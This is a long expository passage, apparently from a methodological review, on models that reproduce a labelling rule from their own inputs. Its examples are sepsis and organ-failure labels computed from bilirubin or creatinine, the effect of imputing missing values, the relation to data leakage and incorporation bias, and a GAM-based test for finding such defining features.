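Most models need a number in every column, so developers fill the gaps, often with a normal value or the mean. The invented patient from earlier had a bilirubin of 2.4 mg/dl and no other organ trouble. If nobody had ordered her bilirubin test and a program had filled in 0.7, a normal value, her liver grade would be 0 instead of 2, her SOFA total would be 0, and a model that had learned the rule would predict "no sepsis". It would make that prediction with the same confidence as for a patient whose measured bilirubin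 was 0.7, because the two rows look the same. For a Mannheim patient whose bilirubin is marked as missing, a model with no other information would do best to estimate a 24% chance of a liver grade of 1 or more. Filling in a normal value brings that estimate close to zero.

The test score may not reveal the error either. If the curator also computed the labels from the filled table, the patient's label would be "no sepsis" and the test would count the prediction as correct. This is common practice for the liver grade. For example, *Association of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) components with mortality* assumed a grade of 0 for every patient without a bilirubin value.

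Filling with the mean can also produce the opposite error. The ten invented patients in the previous section have a median bilirubin of 1.6 mg/dl, but two very high values raise the mean to 3.07. The threshold for a "yes" was 1.9, so if all ten measurements were missing, filling them with the mean would make every patient positive, while using the median would make every patient negative. In Mannheim, the mean evidently fell in the range that the network graded as 0.

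Filling in missing values may also have made healthy patients look ill in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026). Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, and they reached an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 test patients from the same Indian dataset, where 62.5% had the disease. On 97 patients from Boston, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled with the median or most common value from the training data. One model, a logistic regression, then gave every Boston patient the same answer and was right for 23.7% of them, the same accuracy as calling everyone ill, since exactly 23.7% had the disease.

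The study didn't isolate the effect of removing the defining measurements, because the populations differed and the models still had creatinine, from which Eniolade had computed the Boston labels. Filling in the missing values may have contributed to the failure, but we can't tell how much from this study.

### Is a normal value a bad guess?

Often it is a good one. If doctors skip a test because they expect a normal result, and they are usually right, then a normal value is right for most untested patients. Helleberg and colleagues used SOFA to predict death within 30 days and filled first-day gaps with normal values. When they used multiple imputation instead, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, the predictions got worse. Sim and colleagues found the same with a commercial warning system: its AUROC was 0.918 with normal values and 0.827 with multiple imputation.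 (Several of the researchers work for the vendor, and normal values are the system's default, so the comparison favours them somewhat. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) cites earlier work recommending that developers handle gaps the same way in development, testing and use.)

The Mannheim ablation therefore probably exaggerates the average harm. It blanked bilirubin even for patients with severe liver failure, whom doctors would almost certainly have tested. It also gave every patient the same value, whereas an estimate based on the liver enzymes and platelets would have let the network use those inputs indirectly. In a real hospital, the errors would fall mainly on patients whose organ failure nobody has suspected yet, and an early warning would be most useful for those patients.

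Adding a column that marks missing values does not fully solve this. Siddappa and colleagues compared two models for predicting which emergency patients the hospital would admit. One used vital signs and other early data. The other also used laboratory results and a column for whether the patient had any. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Among admitted patients with no laboratory results, the first model flagged 18.8% and the second only 4.2%, although the second found more admitted patients overall. At another hospital, the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Most of the drop at the first hospital occurred because the second model learned that untested patients tend to be at lower risk. Using separate alert thresholds for tested and untested patients raised its share there back to 18.7%.

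Learning from missing tests also depends on testing habits staying the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) studied how testing patterns differ between patients admitted on weekdays and at weekends. A model that learned what a missing test means for weekday admissions may be wrong about weekend ones.

### Do models with observed labels cope better?

The commercial system that Sim and colleagues studied predicts whether a patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours, rather than an organ score. Its inputs include bilirubin, creatinine and platelets, as the Mannheim network's did. When the researchers blanked all the laboratory values and the oxygen saturation, leaving only age and five vital signs, the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.896. The model had evidently also learned to use the vital signs,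 which were enough for a fairly good prediction.

This fits the explanation that a model has nothing to fall back on when its label is computed from the missing measurements. But vital signs may simply predict death and cardiac arrest better than they predict a liver grade, and the researchers used different measures on different patients. A fair comparison would require training the same network twice on the same patients and inputs, once to predict the SOFA-based label and once to predict an observed outcome such as death, then blanking the same input columns for both models.

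## If the definition is right, what is wrong with reproducing it, and is this just data leakage?

An obvious objection is that a model that reproduces the definition does everything anyone could want from it. Medicine has no test for sepsis apart from the definition, so a patient who meets Sepsis-3 has sepsis. A model that reproduces the Sepsis-3 label for every patient is therefore right about every patient.

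Hagmann and colleagues agree that it is "perfectly legitimate to diagnose an illness according to a consensus definition", and that the measurements belong among a model's inputs. They object only to using the same measurements both to make the label and to predict it.

### What a perfect copy is worth

If the definition is right, a program that computes it is also right. The liver rule takes about five lines of code, needs no training data and makes no mistakes. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of measurement points does slightly worse. In the 2021 version of the liver experiment, Hagmann and Riezler gave a network 45 inputs, and it got 98.1% accuracy on the test points. Its errors were mainly in grade 4, the worst liver failure. They remark that programming the thresholds would have been easier.

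Copying a known function can make sense when the function is slow. For example, engineers train networks to imitate simulations that take hours to run. Comparing bilirubin with four thresholds is already fast, so a model that copies the comparison saves no meaningful time.

A model that reproduces the definition might still be useful for patients with a missing measurement, because nobody can apply the rule to them, but those are the patients on whom it fails. Accepting the definition does not excuse this failure. A patient has a bilirubin concentration whether or not a laboratory measures it. If a program fills in a normal value and the model therefore gives her a liver grade of 0, the model can be wrong by Sepsis-3's own standard.

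The infection criterion in Sepsis-3 is different because curators infer it from doctors' orders. A patient without those orders has no "suspected infection" for a model to discover, and a model that relies on the orders can only alert doctors to an infection they already suspect.

Researchers also train models to find out which measurements matter, but when a rule defines the label, the rule has already fixed the answer. SOFA, for example, gives points for low platelet counts. When Schamoni and colleagues used doctors' judgements as labels instead, higher platelet counts were associated with a higher risk of sepsis, which according to Hagmann and Riezler agrees with other research. This is weak evidence about biology, because the weight of one input in a model depends on which related inputs the model includes. But a model that had copied the SOFA rule could not have found this association.

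### Is the definition right?

The replies so far assume that the definition is correct. Whether it is correct is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Similarly, sepsis is inferred from indicators, in this case the SOFA total and the doctors' orders.

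The indicators can be wrong in both directions. A gallstone that blocks the bile duct raises bilirubin. If the patient's bilirubin is above 1.9 and her doctor takes a blood culture and orders an antibiotic as a precaution, she meets the criteria even if she has no infection. SOFA doesn't grade the gut, so a patient whose intestine stops working because of an infection gets no points for that failure.

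The definition has also changed. The first consensus definition, from 1992, required an infection and a systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), which a fever and a fast pulse are enough to establish. In 2016, Sepsis-3 replaced SIRS with organ failure. A patient with an infected wound, a fever, a fast pulse and healthy organs would therefore have met the definition in 2015 but not in 2017. If sepsis were simply whatever the current definition picks out, the task force could not have improved the definition by changing it. Experts who revise a definition because they find the old one inadequate must think that a definition of sepsis can be more or less accurate.

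This does not apply to every label. The law sets the alcohol limit for drivers, and there is no further fact about who is "really" over it. For a label like that, the objection is right about accuracy, and the only remaining problem is that comparing a number with a limit doesn't require a learned model.

Sepsis-3 isn't arbitrary either. Its developers compared candidate criteria by how well they predicted death in hospital, among other things. A model that reproduces Sepsis-3 exactly is as valid as Sepsis-3 and makes the same mistakes. But a model trained on a worse definition could copy it just as easily and score just as well against it.

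The objection supports using consensus definitions to make labels. If Sepsis-3 is a good indicator of the disease, predicting it from other inputs could be useful. But even if the definition is right, a high score from a model that is given the defining features is evidence only that the model has copied the definition.

### The seesaw and the beam balance

Schamoni and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller to explain why a test needs independent evidence. Some people are sitting on a balanced seesaw, and someone wants to check that the law of the lever holds for it.

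The example uses a miniature theory called Archimedean statics. It applies to a set of objects a₁, …, aₙ around a pivot. A function d gives each object's distance from the pivot, negative on one side and positive on the other, and a function g gives its weight, which must be positive. The central law is

d(a₁)·g(a₁) + … + d(aₙ)·g(aₙ) = 0

A child of 20 kg sitting 2 metres to the left balances an adult of 40 kg sitting 1 metre to the right, because −2 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 0. The check goes as follows:

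1. The claim is that the seesaw is an instance of the theory.
2. Checking it requires the distances and the weights. A tape measure gives the distances.
3. Suppose the only way to weigh people is a beam balance, which holds the person on one side of a pivot and counterweights on the other.
4. The beam balance gives the right weight only if it is itself an instance of the theory.
5. The claim about the seesaw therefore presupposes another claim of exactly the same form, and checking that one would again require weights.

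Stegmüller and Joseph Sneed called this the problem of theoretical terms. Weight is a theoretical term of Archimedean statics if every way of measuring it presupposes Archimedean statics. Distance is not a theoretical term of it, because a tape measure works without the law of the lever. In practice, a spring scale avoids the problem by measuring weight from how far a spring stretches.

Sneed's alternative solution was to claim only that some weights exist that would satisfy the law. This claim is almost empty for one seesaw with one person on each side, since suitable positive weights always exist. Balzer and Brendel instead require that the quantity to be measured be disjoint from the other parts of the measurement theory (its other functions, objects and hypotheses), and that those parts determine it uniquely.

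For sepsis, Schamoni and colleagues treat the model's weighted combination of measurements as the theory, and the prediction that a patient has sepsis as the claim to check. The label takes the place of the scale. Their examples are two earlier models, by Henry and co-workers (2015) and by Djagilev and Saria (2016). Both studies labelled patients as having SIRS if they met at least two of four criteria: a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre. Both also used those four measurements as inputs. Training then puts high weights on the four measurements, and checking the predictions against the label confirms those weights.

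### How well does the analogy fit?

It works well as an argument for the spring scale but less well as a description of a circle. A laboratory measures bilirubin without any theory of sepsis, and the curator computes the label without using the model, so no measurement presupposes the model it is used to test. The liver grade alone arguably meets the conditions of Balzer and Brendel, because it is a different quantity from bilirubin and bilirubin determines it uniquely. The problem is that bilirubin is also an input to the model that the label is supposed to test. The 2023 paper's phrase "double usage" describes this more accurately than "circle".

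The medical case is also worse than the seesaw because no model's result can count against the definition. A beam balance with equal arms relies only on a special case of the law, that equal weights at equal distances balance. If the true law used the square of the distance, the balance would still give 20 kg for the child and 40 kg for the adult, but the seesaw would tip towards the child, since 4 × 20 is more than 1 × 40. That result would refute the theory even though the weights came from a beam balance. When the label is computed from the definition, a model's agreement with the labels only shows how well it has reproduced the rule, so neither a match nor a mismatch is evidence for or against Sepsis-3.

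One alternative is to take the sepsis label from a source other than the definition. Schamoni and colleagues mention a model by Lipton and co-workers (2016) that predicts diagnosis codes and excludes all such codes from its inputs. For their own model, they used senior doctors' daily judgements as labels. The doctors know the official criteria, so their judgements are not fully independent of the definition. Hagmann and Riezler acknowledge this influence but consider it minimal, because the doctors' judgements agreed only weakly with Sepsis-3.

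### Is it data leakage?

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) repeats Kaufman and co-workers' standard definition of data leakage as the use of information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. In one well-known example, patient ID numbers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative cases came from different institutions, each with its own range of numbers.

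Hagmann and colleagues argue that defining features are different from data leakage. A leaking input is illegitimate in itself, but a model may use bilirubin to diagnose a patient, just as a doctor may. Bilirubin causes a problem only when the label was computed from it.

This argument works for bilirubin but not for every defining feature. Hagmann and Riezler call examiner citations "leaks from the future", so an input can define the label and still be a leak. The argument also depends on reading "legitimately" as a matter of timing and access. The wording that Hagmann and colleagues quote from Kaufman and co-workers refers to information that should not be "legitimately available to mine from", with no mention of prediction time. One could argue that this covers the information that defines the label.

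In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define leakage more broadly, as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from data collection, sampling or processing and is absent from the population the scientific claim is about. One of their eight types is the use of illegitimate features. Their example is a model that uses blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. They object that a new patient would not be taking the drugs yet, and that if the drugs are already known, the prediction is trivial. The second objection applies to bilirubin even when the laboratory result arrives on time. They do not divide this type further, because judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the field.

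Under their definition, the answer depends on what a paper claims. If it claims to predict Sepsis-3 status, the relation between the SOFA measurements and the label is not spurious, because it is the same in every hospital. There is then no leakage, and the claim is true but trivial. If the paper claims to detect the disease, there is leakage, because the exact fit between measurements and label is an artefact of the labelling and would not exist at the bedside. The objection at the start of this section supports only the first claim, so a researcher who relies on it cannot present the same score as evidence for the second.

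Whether a defining feature counts as a shortcut also depends on the target. Hagmann and colleagues point out that a shortcut relies on an accidental link to the label, which a defining feature does not. If the target is the disease, however, a bilirubin threshold is a kind of shortcut, because it works on all data with Sepsis-3 labels but gives the wrong answer for the patient with the gallstone.

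Some recent work calls the problem leakage. Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, review 19 studies and distinguish three kinds. In "direct" leakage, an input appears in the diagnostic criteria for the disease, as creatinine does. In "proxy" leakage, an input is nearly redundant with such a criterion, and in "temporal" leakage, an input dates from after the outcome. They describe direct leakage much as the Heidelberg group would, saying that the inputs are "definitional components of the outcome" and that the models reconstruct the diagnostic rule.

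However, their test for direct leakage uses the criteria for the disease, which may differ from the rule that produced the labels. Eight of the 19 studies used the same public dataset of 400 patients, which is supplied with a diagnosis for each patient. Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, found that creatinine and albumin alone predicted this diagnosis with 87.5% accuracy. Removing creatinine and blood urea from the full set of inputs lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. If a curator had computed the label from creatinine and albumin, those two inputs should have reproduced it almost perfectly, as bilirubin does with the liver grade. The dataset's many missing values could explain some of the gap. Creatinine is part of how doctors define kidney disease, but there is no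 good evidence that it is a defining feature of this label.

### Older names for the problem

Medicine and psychology had been discussing close relatives of the problem for decades before Hagmann and colleagues called it new.

The term "incorporation bias" has been used in research on diagnostic tests since the 1970s. Researchers measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference diagnosis. If the doctors who made the reference diagnosis used the new test's result, the test is partly being compared with itself, and its accuracy looks too high.

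*Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* (2026) deals with this bias in sepsis. A panel of doctors decided which patients had sepsis and which had only SIRS, partly from clinical and laboratory values that the researchers later used as predictors. The panel did not see the results of two blood tests, SeptiCyte RAPID and procalcitonin, so those two were free of the bias. To see how much the other values mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with seven inputs, set its coefficients to zero one at a time and in combination, and measured the change in AUROC. Setting a coefficient to zero has much the same effect as blanking a standardised input, as the Heidelberg group did with bilirubin. Unlike a computed label, the panel's diagnoses involved judgement, so they could reflect things that no single input determines.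 A computed label is the extreme case of incorporation bias, in which the inputs fully determine the diagnosis.

Psychologists who study hiring have a similar concept, criterion contamination. Suppose a company gives its new employees an aptitude test and a year later compares the scores with supervisors' ratings, its measure of success. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate high scorers more generously, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. Using a defining feature is like calculating the ratings from the test scores.

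The clearest precedent is PROBAST, a checklist from 2019 for judging the risk of bias in studies of medical prediction models. *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*, a review that applied the checklist, reprints its questions. One of them is "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" This is almost exactly the question that the 2023 paper raises, four years earlier and in a standard tool. Here is how a model with Sepsis-3 labels and the SOFA measurements among its inputs would do on four of the questions:

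| PROBAST question, in short | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Are the predictors available when the model is meant to be used? | Yes, if the laboratory results are back |
| Did the study use a standard or prespecified outcome definition? | Yes |
| Does the outcome definition exclude the predictors? | No |
| Did someone determine the outcome without knowing the predictors? | No |

The first and third questions are separate, which supports Hagmann and colleagues in distinguishing defining features from inputs that are unavailable when the model is used. The second and third conflict here, because using the official definition gives the study a good mark on the second question but causes the bad mark on the third.

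Reviewers apply the third question fairly broadly. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention* faults five studies on it. In one example, the outcome includes heart failure, and the predictors include the share of blood that the heart pumps out at each beat. That measurement is closely tied to heart failure, but the review does not show that anyone computed the outcome from it. PROBAST+AI, which updated the checklist for machine learning in 2025, keeps the outcome as one of its four areas. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it.

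Incorporation bias and criterion contamination are only warnings that a performance estimate is too high. The Heidelberg group added that the model itself is damaged, because it has no fallback. The group also proposed a way to detect this problem from data, whereas a checklist cannot detect it when nobody has documented the labelling rule.

### What turns on the name

People who think of the problem as leakage will probably use the usual leakage checks, most of which will miss it. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates ordinary leakage with a dataset of 60 random labels and 10,000 columns of noise, which contains nothing to learn. Choosing the best columns on all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Choosing them separately within each training set corrects the procedure and removes the false result, lowering accuracy to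 51.7%, which is about chance.

With a defining feature, the procedure has no fault to repair. The eight scenarios in that guide concern unstable estimates and how researchers split, process or reuse their data, and a network that had reproduced the liver rule would do well under the corrected version of every design. It would also pass a permutation test, in which researchers shuffle the labels and check that accuracy falls to chance, because shuffling breaks the link between bilirubin and the grade.

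The kidney dataset shows a similar pattern, whatever the origin of its labels. Yang and Zhao kept every learned step of the data preparation inside the training sets and still got an accuracy of 98.7% and an AUROC of 1.00. Preparing all the data together before splitting it, a common form of leakage, changed the average accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. Removing the kidney, urine and blood measurements reduced accuracy to 89%. They conclude that the near-perfect scores depend largely on inputs that are consequences of established kidney disease or part of its definition.

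Calling defining features "leakage" also makes them harder to count. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of reviews that found leakage, uses one category for illegitimate features across fields including medicine, law and sustainable energy. A reader cannot tell from that category how many papers used an input that defined the label and how many used one that was not yet available at prediction time.

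It also affects what people do about the problem. People usually delete a leaking input, which is correct for examiner citations. But deleting bilirubin would remove a useful measurement that the hospital often has. Someone who sees that the problem is the combination of input and label can also consider keeping bilirubin and getting the label from another source.

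## How can defining features be detected in a dataset or a trained model?

The usual leakage checks don't catch a model that has copied its labelling rule, and a checklist helps only if somebody has recorded how the labels were assigned. The Heidelberg group therefore proposed a test that needs only the data. Hagmann and Riezler published the first version in 2021, and Hagmann and colleagues extended it in 2023. The analyst fits a simple statistical model whose parts can be plotted, and looks for a small set of inputs that predicts the label almost exactly, so that the other inputs add nothing to the prediction.

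### Generalized additive models, data fit and complexity

A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one fitted curve per input:

g(E[Y | x]) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[Y | x] is the average label for patients with inputs x. The link function g converts it to a convenient scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no label. The analyst can omit g for a grade from 0 to 4. The predicted liver grade is then the sum of the curves' heights at the patient's values, so a plot of the bilirubin curve shows everything that bilirubin contributes to the prediction.

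Each curve is usually a spline, a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, which are often bump-shaped. As Wood (2020) explains in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, a sufficiently flexible curve would pass through every data point, noise included. The fitting procedure therefore subtracts a penalty for bending from the measure of fit:

(λ/2) ∫ f″(x)² dx

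With λ = 0 the curve can bend freely, and with a very large λ it becomes a straight line.

The penalty shrinks the weights, so counting them would overstate a curve's complexity. The effective degrees of freedom correct for this by multiplying the number of weights by their average shrinkage factor. Wood fitted a curve with 50 basis functions to yearly global temperatures and got 11.7 effective degrees of freedom, so the curve was about as flexible as an unpenalised one with 12 weights.

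The data fit D² compares the model's errors with those of a constant guess. If yₙ is the label of example n, μₙ the model's prediction and ȳ the average label, then

D² = 1 − Σ(yₙ − μₙ)² / Σ(yₙ − ȳ)²

This formula is for normally distributed errors, where D² equals R². For other kinds of label, the deviance replaces the squared errors. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a perfect fit and the model.

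For example, four of the ten invented patients from earlier have the label 1 and six have 0, so the constant guess is 0.4 and its squared errors add up to 2.4. A model that cuts ALAT at 60 predicts 0.75 above the cut and 0.17 below it. Its squared errors add up to 1.58, so D² is 1 − 1.58/2.4 = 34%. A cut on bilirubin at 1.9 makes no errors, so its D² is 100%.

### The two steps

The analyst starts with a list of candidate inputs, for instance those that correlate most strongly with the label.

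1. Fit a GAM to every subset of the candidates and keep the one with the highest D², provided that it is close to 100%. If several tie, keep the one with the fewest effective degrees of freedom.
2. Add the other inputs to this model and fit it again. If their curves go flat at zero, which the group calls nullification, the inputs from step 1 are the defining features.

For the liver grade, Hagmann and colleagues tested five candidate inputs: bilirubin, the liver enzymes ASAT and ALAT, a clotting test and the platelet count. Every GAM that included bilirubin had a D² of 100%. The simplest of these used bilirubin alone and had 100.9 effective degrees of freedom, compared with 109.9 for the next simplest, which added the clotting test. A GAM with only the other four inputs had a D² of 26%, and all four of its curves clearly rose or fell, but they were flat once bilirubin was included. The bilirubin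 curve was a step function, with steps at the four SOFA thresholds.

Splines are smooth, so they need many degrees of freedom to imitate jumps, even for a rule with only four thresholds. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) note in their review, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, that overly smooth curves miss sharp jumps in the data. Hagmann and Riezler gave the bilirubin curve 100 knots, the points where the pieces of a spline join. With only a few knots, the steps would have become slopes and the D² would have been lower.

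The same two steps gave these results on all four datasets:

| Label | Inputs found in step 1 | D² without them | D² with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver grade | bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney grade | creatinine, urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | suspected infection | 6% | 98% |
| Patent relevance | the three citation columns | 62% | 100% |

The patent result from the 2021 paper is the cleanest because the labelling rule is itself a sum. The three citation columns needed only 5 degrees of freedom, and the curves for the two text scores became exactly flat. The website of Riezler and Hagmann's textbook *Validity, Reliability, and Significance* (2022) provides data and code for the liver, kidney and patent examples.

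### The nullification proposition and its assumptions

Because of how the curator made the label, the other inputs cannot improve the prediction. This alone does not guarantee that a fitted GAM will give them flat curves, so the group offers a proposition. Suppose that a rule *l* computes the label from the inputs x₁ to xᵤ, that some GAM can approximate *l*, and that the analyst fits the GAM by maximum likelihood. Then, as the number of examples grows, the fitted curve of every defining feature converges to a nonzero curve, and the curve of every other input converges to zero.

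The proof relies on the estimator being consistent, which means that its probability of missing the true parameters by more than any given margin goes to zero as the amount of data grows. Statisticians have proved consistency for GAMs built from splines. Here the true model is the labelling rule, which is assumed to be a GAM with zero curves for the inputs it does not use. If only one set of parameters describes that GAM, the estimates must converge to that set, so the estimated curves for the unused inputs converge to zero. Hagmann and colleagues point out that nobody has shown consistency for neural additive models, which replace the splines with small neural networks.

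Futrell (2023), reviewing the book *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, describes nullification as happening in the limit of large data. The Mannheim dataset has many rows, but they are half-hourly readings from only 620 patients, and a patient's values at 10:00 and 10:30 are often identical, so the dataset contains much less independent information than its row count suggests. This hardly matters for the liver grade, because predicting it from bilirubin leaves no errors for the other inputs to explain.

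The requirement that only one set of parameters describes the rule is more difficult to meet. Raising the bilirubin curve by 1 everywhere and lowering the ALAT curve by 1 changes no predictions, so software forces each curve to average zero. Concurvity is a harder problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) defines it as a linear relationship between inputs after each has been transformed by its own curve. In the extreme case that Zhang and colleagues discuss, two inputs are identical, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

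A clinical table can easily contain the defining measurement twice, for example with bilirubin in milligrams per decilitre in one column and in micromoles per litre in another. Each column alone reaches 100% in step 1. In step 2 the fit can divide the staircase between them in any proportion, so the second column need not go flat and the test may fail. The analyst would have to notice the copies and treat them as a single input.

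Imperfect stand-ins are less of a problem when the label is computed, because a computed label has no noise. If the GAM can express the rule, a stand-in that is wrong for some patients cannot predict the label as well as an exact input. By contrast, in an artificial example with noisy labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced one of three inputs with a closely related one, and the prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, too little for an analyst to choose confidently between the two models.

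### Why the kidney rule stops at 95%

The kidney rule takes the higher of two grades, whereas a sum of two curves counts both. How much this lowers D² depends on the mix of patients. In an invented example with 100 patients, a simplified rule labels a patient "yes" if either measurement is abnormal. Neither measurement is abnormal in 70 patients, only creatinine is in 10, only urine is in 10, and both are in 10. The best sum predicts 0.05 for patients with no abnormal measurement, 0.68 for those with one and 1.32 for those with two. Its D² is 85%, although the two measurements completely determine the label. Adding a joint term for the two measurements would raise D² to 100%.

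In the Mannheim data, most readings with very high creatinine came with very low urine output, so high creatinine seldom decided the grade on its own. Hagmann and Riezler found that the curve for urine alone came close to the official steps. The creatinine curve matched its thresholds less well because few patients had high creatinine and normal urine output. Some of the missing 5% may be unrelated to the maximum. The two kidney curves together had only 20 effective degrees of freedom, a fifth as many as the bilirubin curve, and may have smoothed out the steps.

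### Why the test missed half of Sepsis-3

For the Sepsis-3 label, the candidates were suspected infection, the highest SOFA total in the last 24 hours, white blood cells, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), sodium and cardiac output. The test identified only suspected infection as a defining feature. The SOFA total had a flat curve, even though it is the other half of the definition.

Hagmann and colleagues attribute this to how sick the Mannheim patients were. Of the 28,122 observations with an infection, 27,600 (98.1%) also met the SOFA criterion. This overlap accounts almost exactly for the reported data fit. A model that predicts 0.981 for every infected observation and 0 for the rest has squared errors that sum to about 512. The sum is about 25,200 for a constant guess across all the training points, so the model's D² is 98%.

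The form of the GAM is probably another reason the SOFA total didn't explain the remaining 2%. It could have, since it decides exactly those 522 cases. But the total matters only for patients with a suspected infection, and a GAM fits a single SOFA curve for everyone. Lowering that curve for totals below 2 would improve the predictions for the 522 cases but push those for uninfected patients with healthy organs below zero. A joint curve for infection and SOFA would avoid this.

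The 6% in the table is the data fit with one of the two defining features still present, because the GAM without suspected infection kept the SOFA total. Nearly every patient in intensive care has some organ failure, so a high total is weak evidence of infection.

On a general ward, the additive form could hide the rule. Suppose half the patients have a suspected infection, half have a SOFA total of 2 or more, and the two are unrelated. Infection alone then gives a D² of 33%, and the best sum of both gives 67%. An analyst expecting a figure near 100% would conclude that the dataset has no defining features.

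Working in log-odds solves this problem. If the model starts at −15 and adds 10 for an infection and 10 for a high SOFA total, the log-odds are positive only when both are present. The same method works for "at least one of the two" if the model starts at −5. It cannot produce "exactly one of the two", because the second condition would have to raise the log-odds when the first is absent and lower them when it is present, and in a sum each condition always adds the same amount.

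### Testing a trained model

An analyst can apply the same two steps to a trained model by replacing the labels with the model's predictions on a set of test inputs. This method doesn't require access to the training data or the model's internals, so a hospital could use it to learn what a purchased sepsis alarm responds to.

Hagmann and colleagues tried this on the liver network with 43 inputs. They chose the five inputs that correlated most with its predictions: bilirubin, platelets, cardiac output, urine output and blood vessel resistance. Bilirubin alone reproduced the predictions with a D² of 99%, and its curve was again a staircase. The other four reached a D² of 40% without bilirubin, and their curves went flat when it was included. The 2021 paper reports similar tests on three earlier networks.

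| Source of the predictions | D² without the defining features | D² with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liver network, 2023 | 40% | 99% |
| Liver network trained without bilirubin, 2023 | 34% | 39% |
| Liver network, 2021 | 70% | 99% |
| Kidney network, 2021 | 61% | 93% |
| Patent network, 2021 | 69% | 100% |

The middle-column figures for the two ordinary liver networks are 40% and 70%, although the GAMs used the same five candidates. The 2021 network had 45 inputs instead of 43, which hardly seems enough to explain the difference. The conclusion depends on the figure with bilirubin, which is 99% for both networks, but the size of the jump to 99% evidently varies.

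The network trained without bilirubin served as a control. All five of the best GAMs for its predictions still included bilirubin, because bilirubin correlates with the enzymes and other values that the network did use and so helped the GAMs imitate its predictions. An input's presence in the best GAM is therefore no evidence that the model uses it. Unlike for the first network, the best D² was only 39%, and the other curves kept their shape when bilirubin was included.

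Hagmann and colleagues conclude that the first network must have had access to bilirubin. This is slightly too strong, since a network given a ready-made liver grade would produce the same staircase. The GAM also describes only how the network behaves on the test rows, all of which have a bilirubin value. It would not reveal a fallback that the network uses only when bilirubin is missing, so the blanking experiment described earlier is also needed.

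In the second edition of *Validity, Reliability, and Significance* (2024), Riezler and Hagmann write that the test applies in principle to any black-box model, including large language models available only through a company's interface. In practice, a GAM needs a table of numbers, but the input to a language model is text, so someone first has to decide which properties of the text to measure. The test cannot find a defining feature that is missing from the table.

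### Where the search can fail

Each additional candidate doubles the number of subsets. Five candidates give 31 non-empty subsets and six give 63, but the 43 inputs of the liver network give about 8.8 trillion. At one GAM per second, the search would take 279,000 years. Limiting it to sets of at most three inputs leaves a manageable 13,287, but would miss the full Sepsis-3 rule, which uses about a dozen measurements. Starting with a single GAM on all 43 inputs would take far less computation, and an analyst could see at once which curves are flat.

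Hagmann and colleagues avoid the problem by shortlisting candidates according to their correlation with the label. Ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a rule that both high and low values satisfy. The older SIRS criteria, for example, include a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C. If equal numbers of patients have temperatures of 35, 37 and 39 °C, the correlation between temperature and this criterion is exactly zero. Temperature would be left off the shortlist, even though a GAM would have fitted its U-shaped curve. Ranking each input by the D² of a GAM fitted to that input alone would fix this.

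A shortlist of inputs also weakens step 2. In the kidney example, Hagmann and colleagues showed that four other inputs went flat, but they left about 37 inputs out of the GAM, and one of those could in theory account for part of the missing 5%.

Rules that combine inputs need joint curves, and 43 inputs form 903 pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the number of inputs that a term may combine, so most software stops at pairs and picks them one at a time. The rule for suspected infection combines inputs because it depends on the gap between the culture time and the antibiotic time. The Heidelberg group's table already had a column for suspected infection, which made the task much easier than it would be with the raw order times. Rules that use past measurements cause a similar problem. If the label uses the highest SOFA total of the last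 24 hours and each row has only the current measurements, part of the rule's input is in earlier rows.

There is also no agreed threshold for "close to 100%". For the kidney grade, a GAM with both defining features reached a D² of 95%. In the patent data, a GAM also reached 95% without the applicant's citations, one of the defining features. Its complexity was 22, compared with 5 for the full set, which was a better sign of the missing feature than its D².

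A strong input can also pass both steps without anybody having computed the label from it. Suppose a clinic weighs every patient on two scales, and a model predicts the second reading from the first and 40 other inputs. The D² will be close to 100%, and age, height and blood pressure will have flat curves, even though the second reading is a separate measurement. Hagmann and colleagues write that defining features nullify even powerful inputs, while powerful inputs do not have this effect. That is true of the liver enzymes, but any input that contains all the information the others carry about the label will nullify them. The shape of the curve is often more informative. The two scales produce a straight line, whereas a staircase with steps at published cut-offs is hard to explain unless a formula was used to compute the label.

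### Trees and single-input scores

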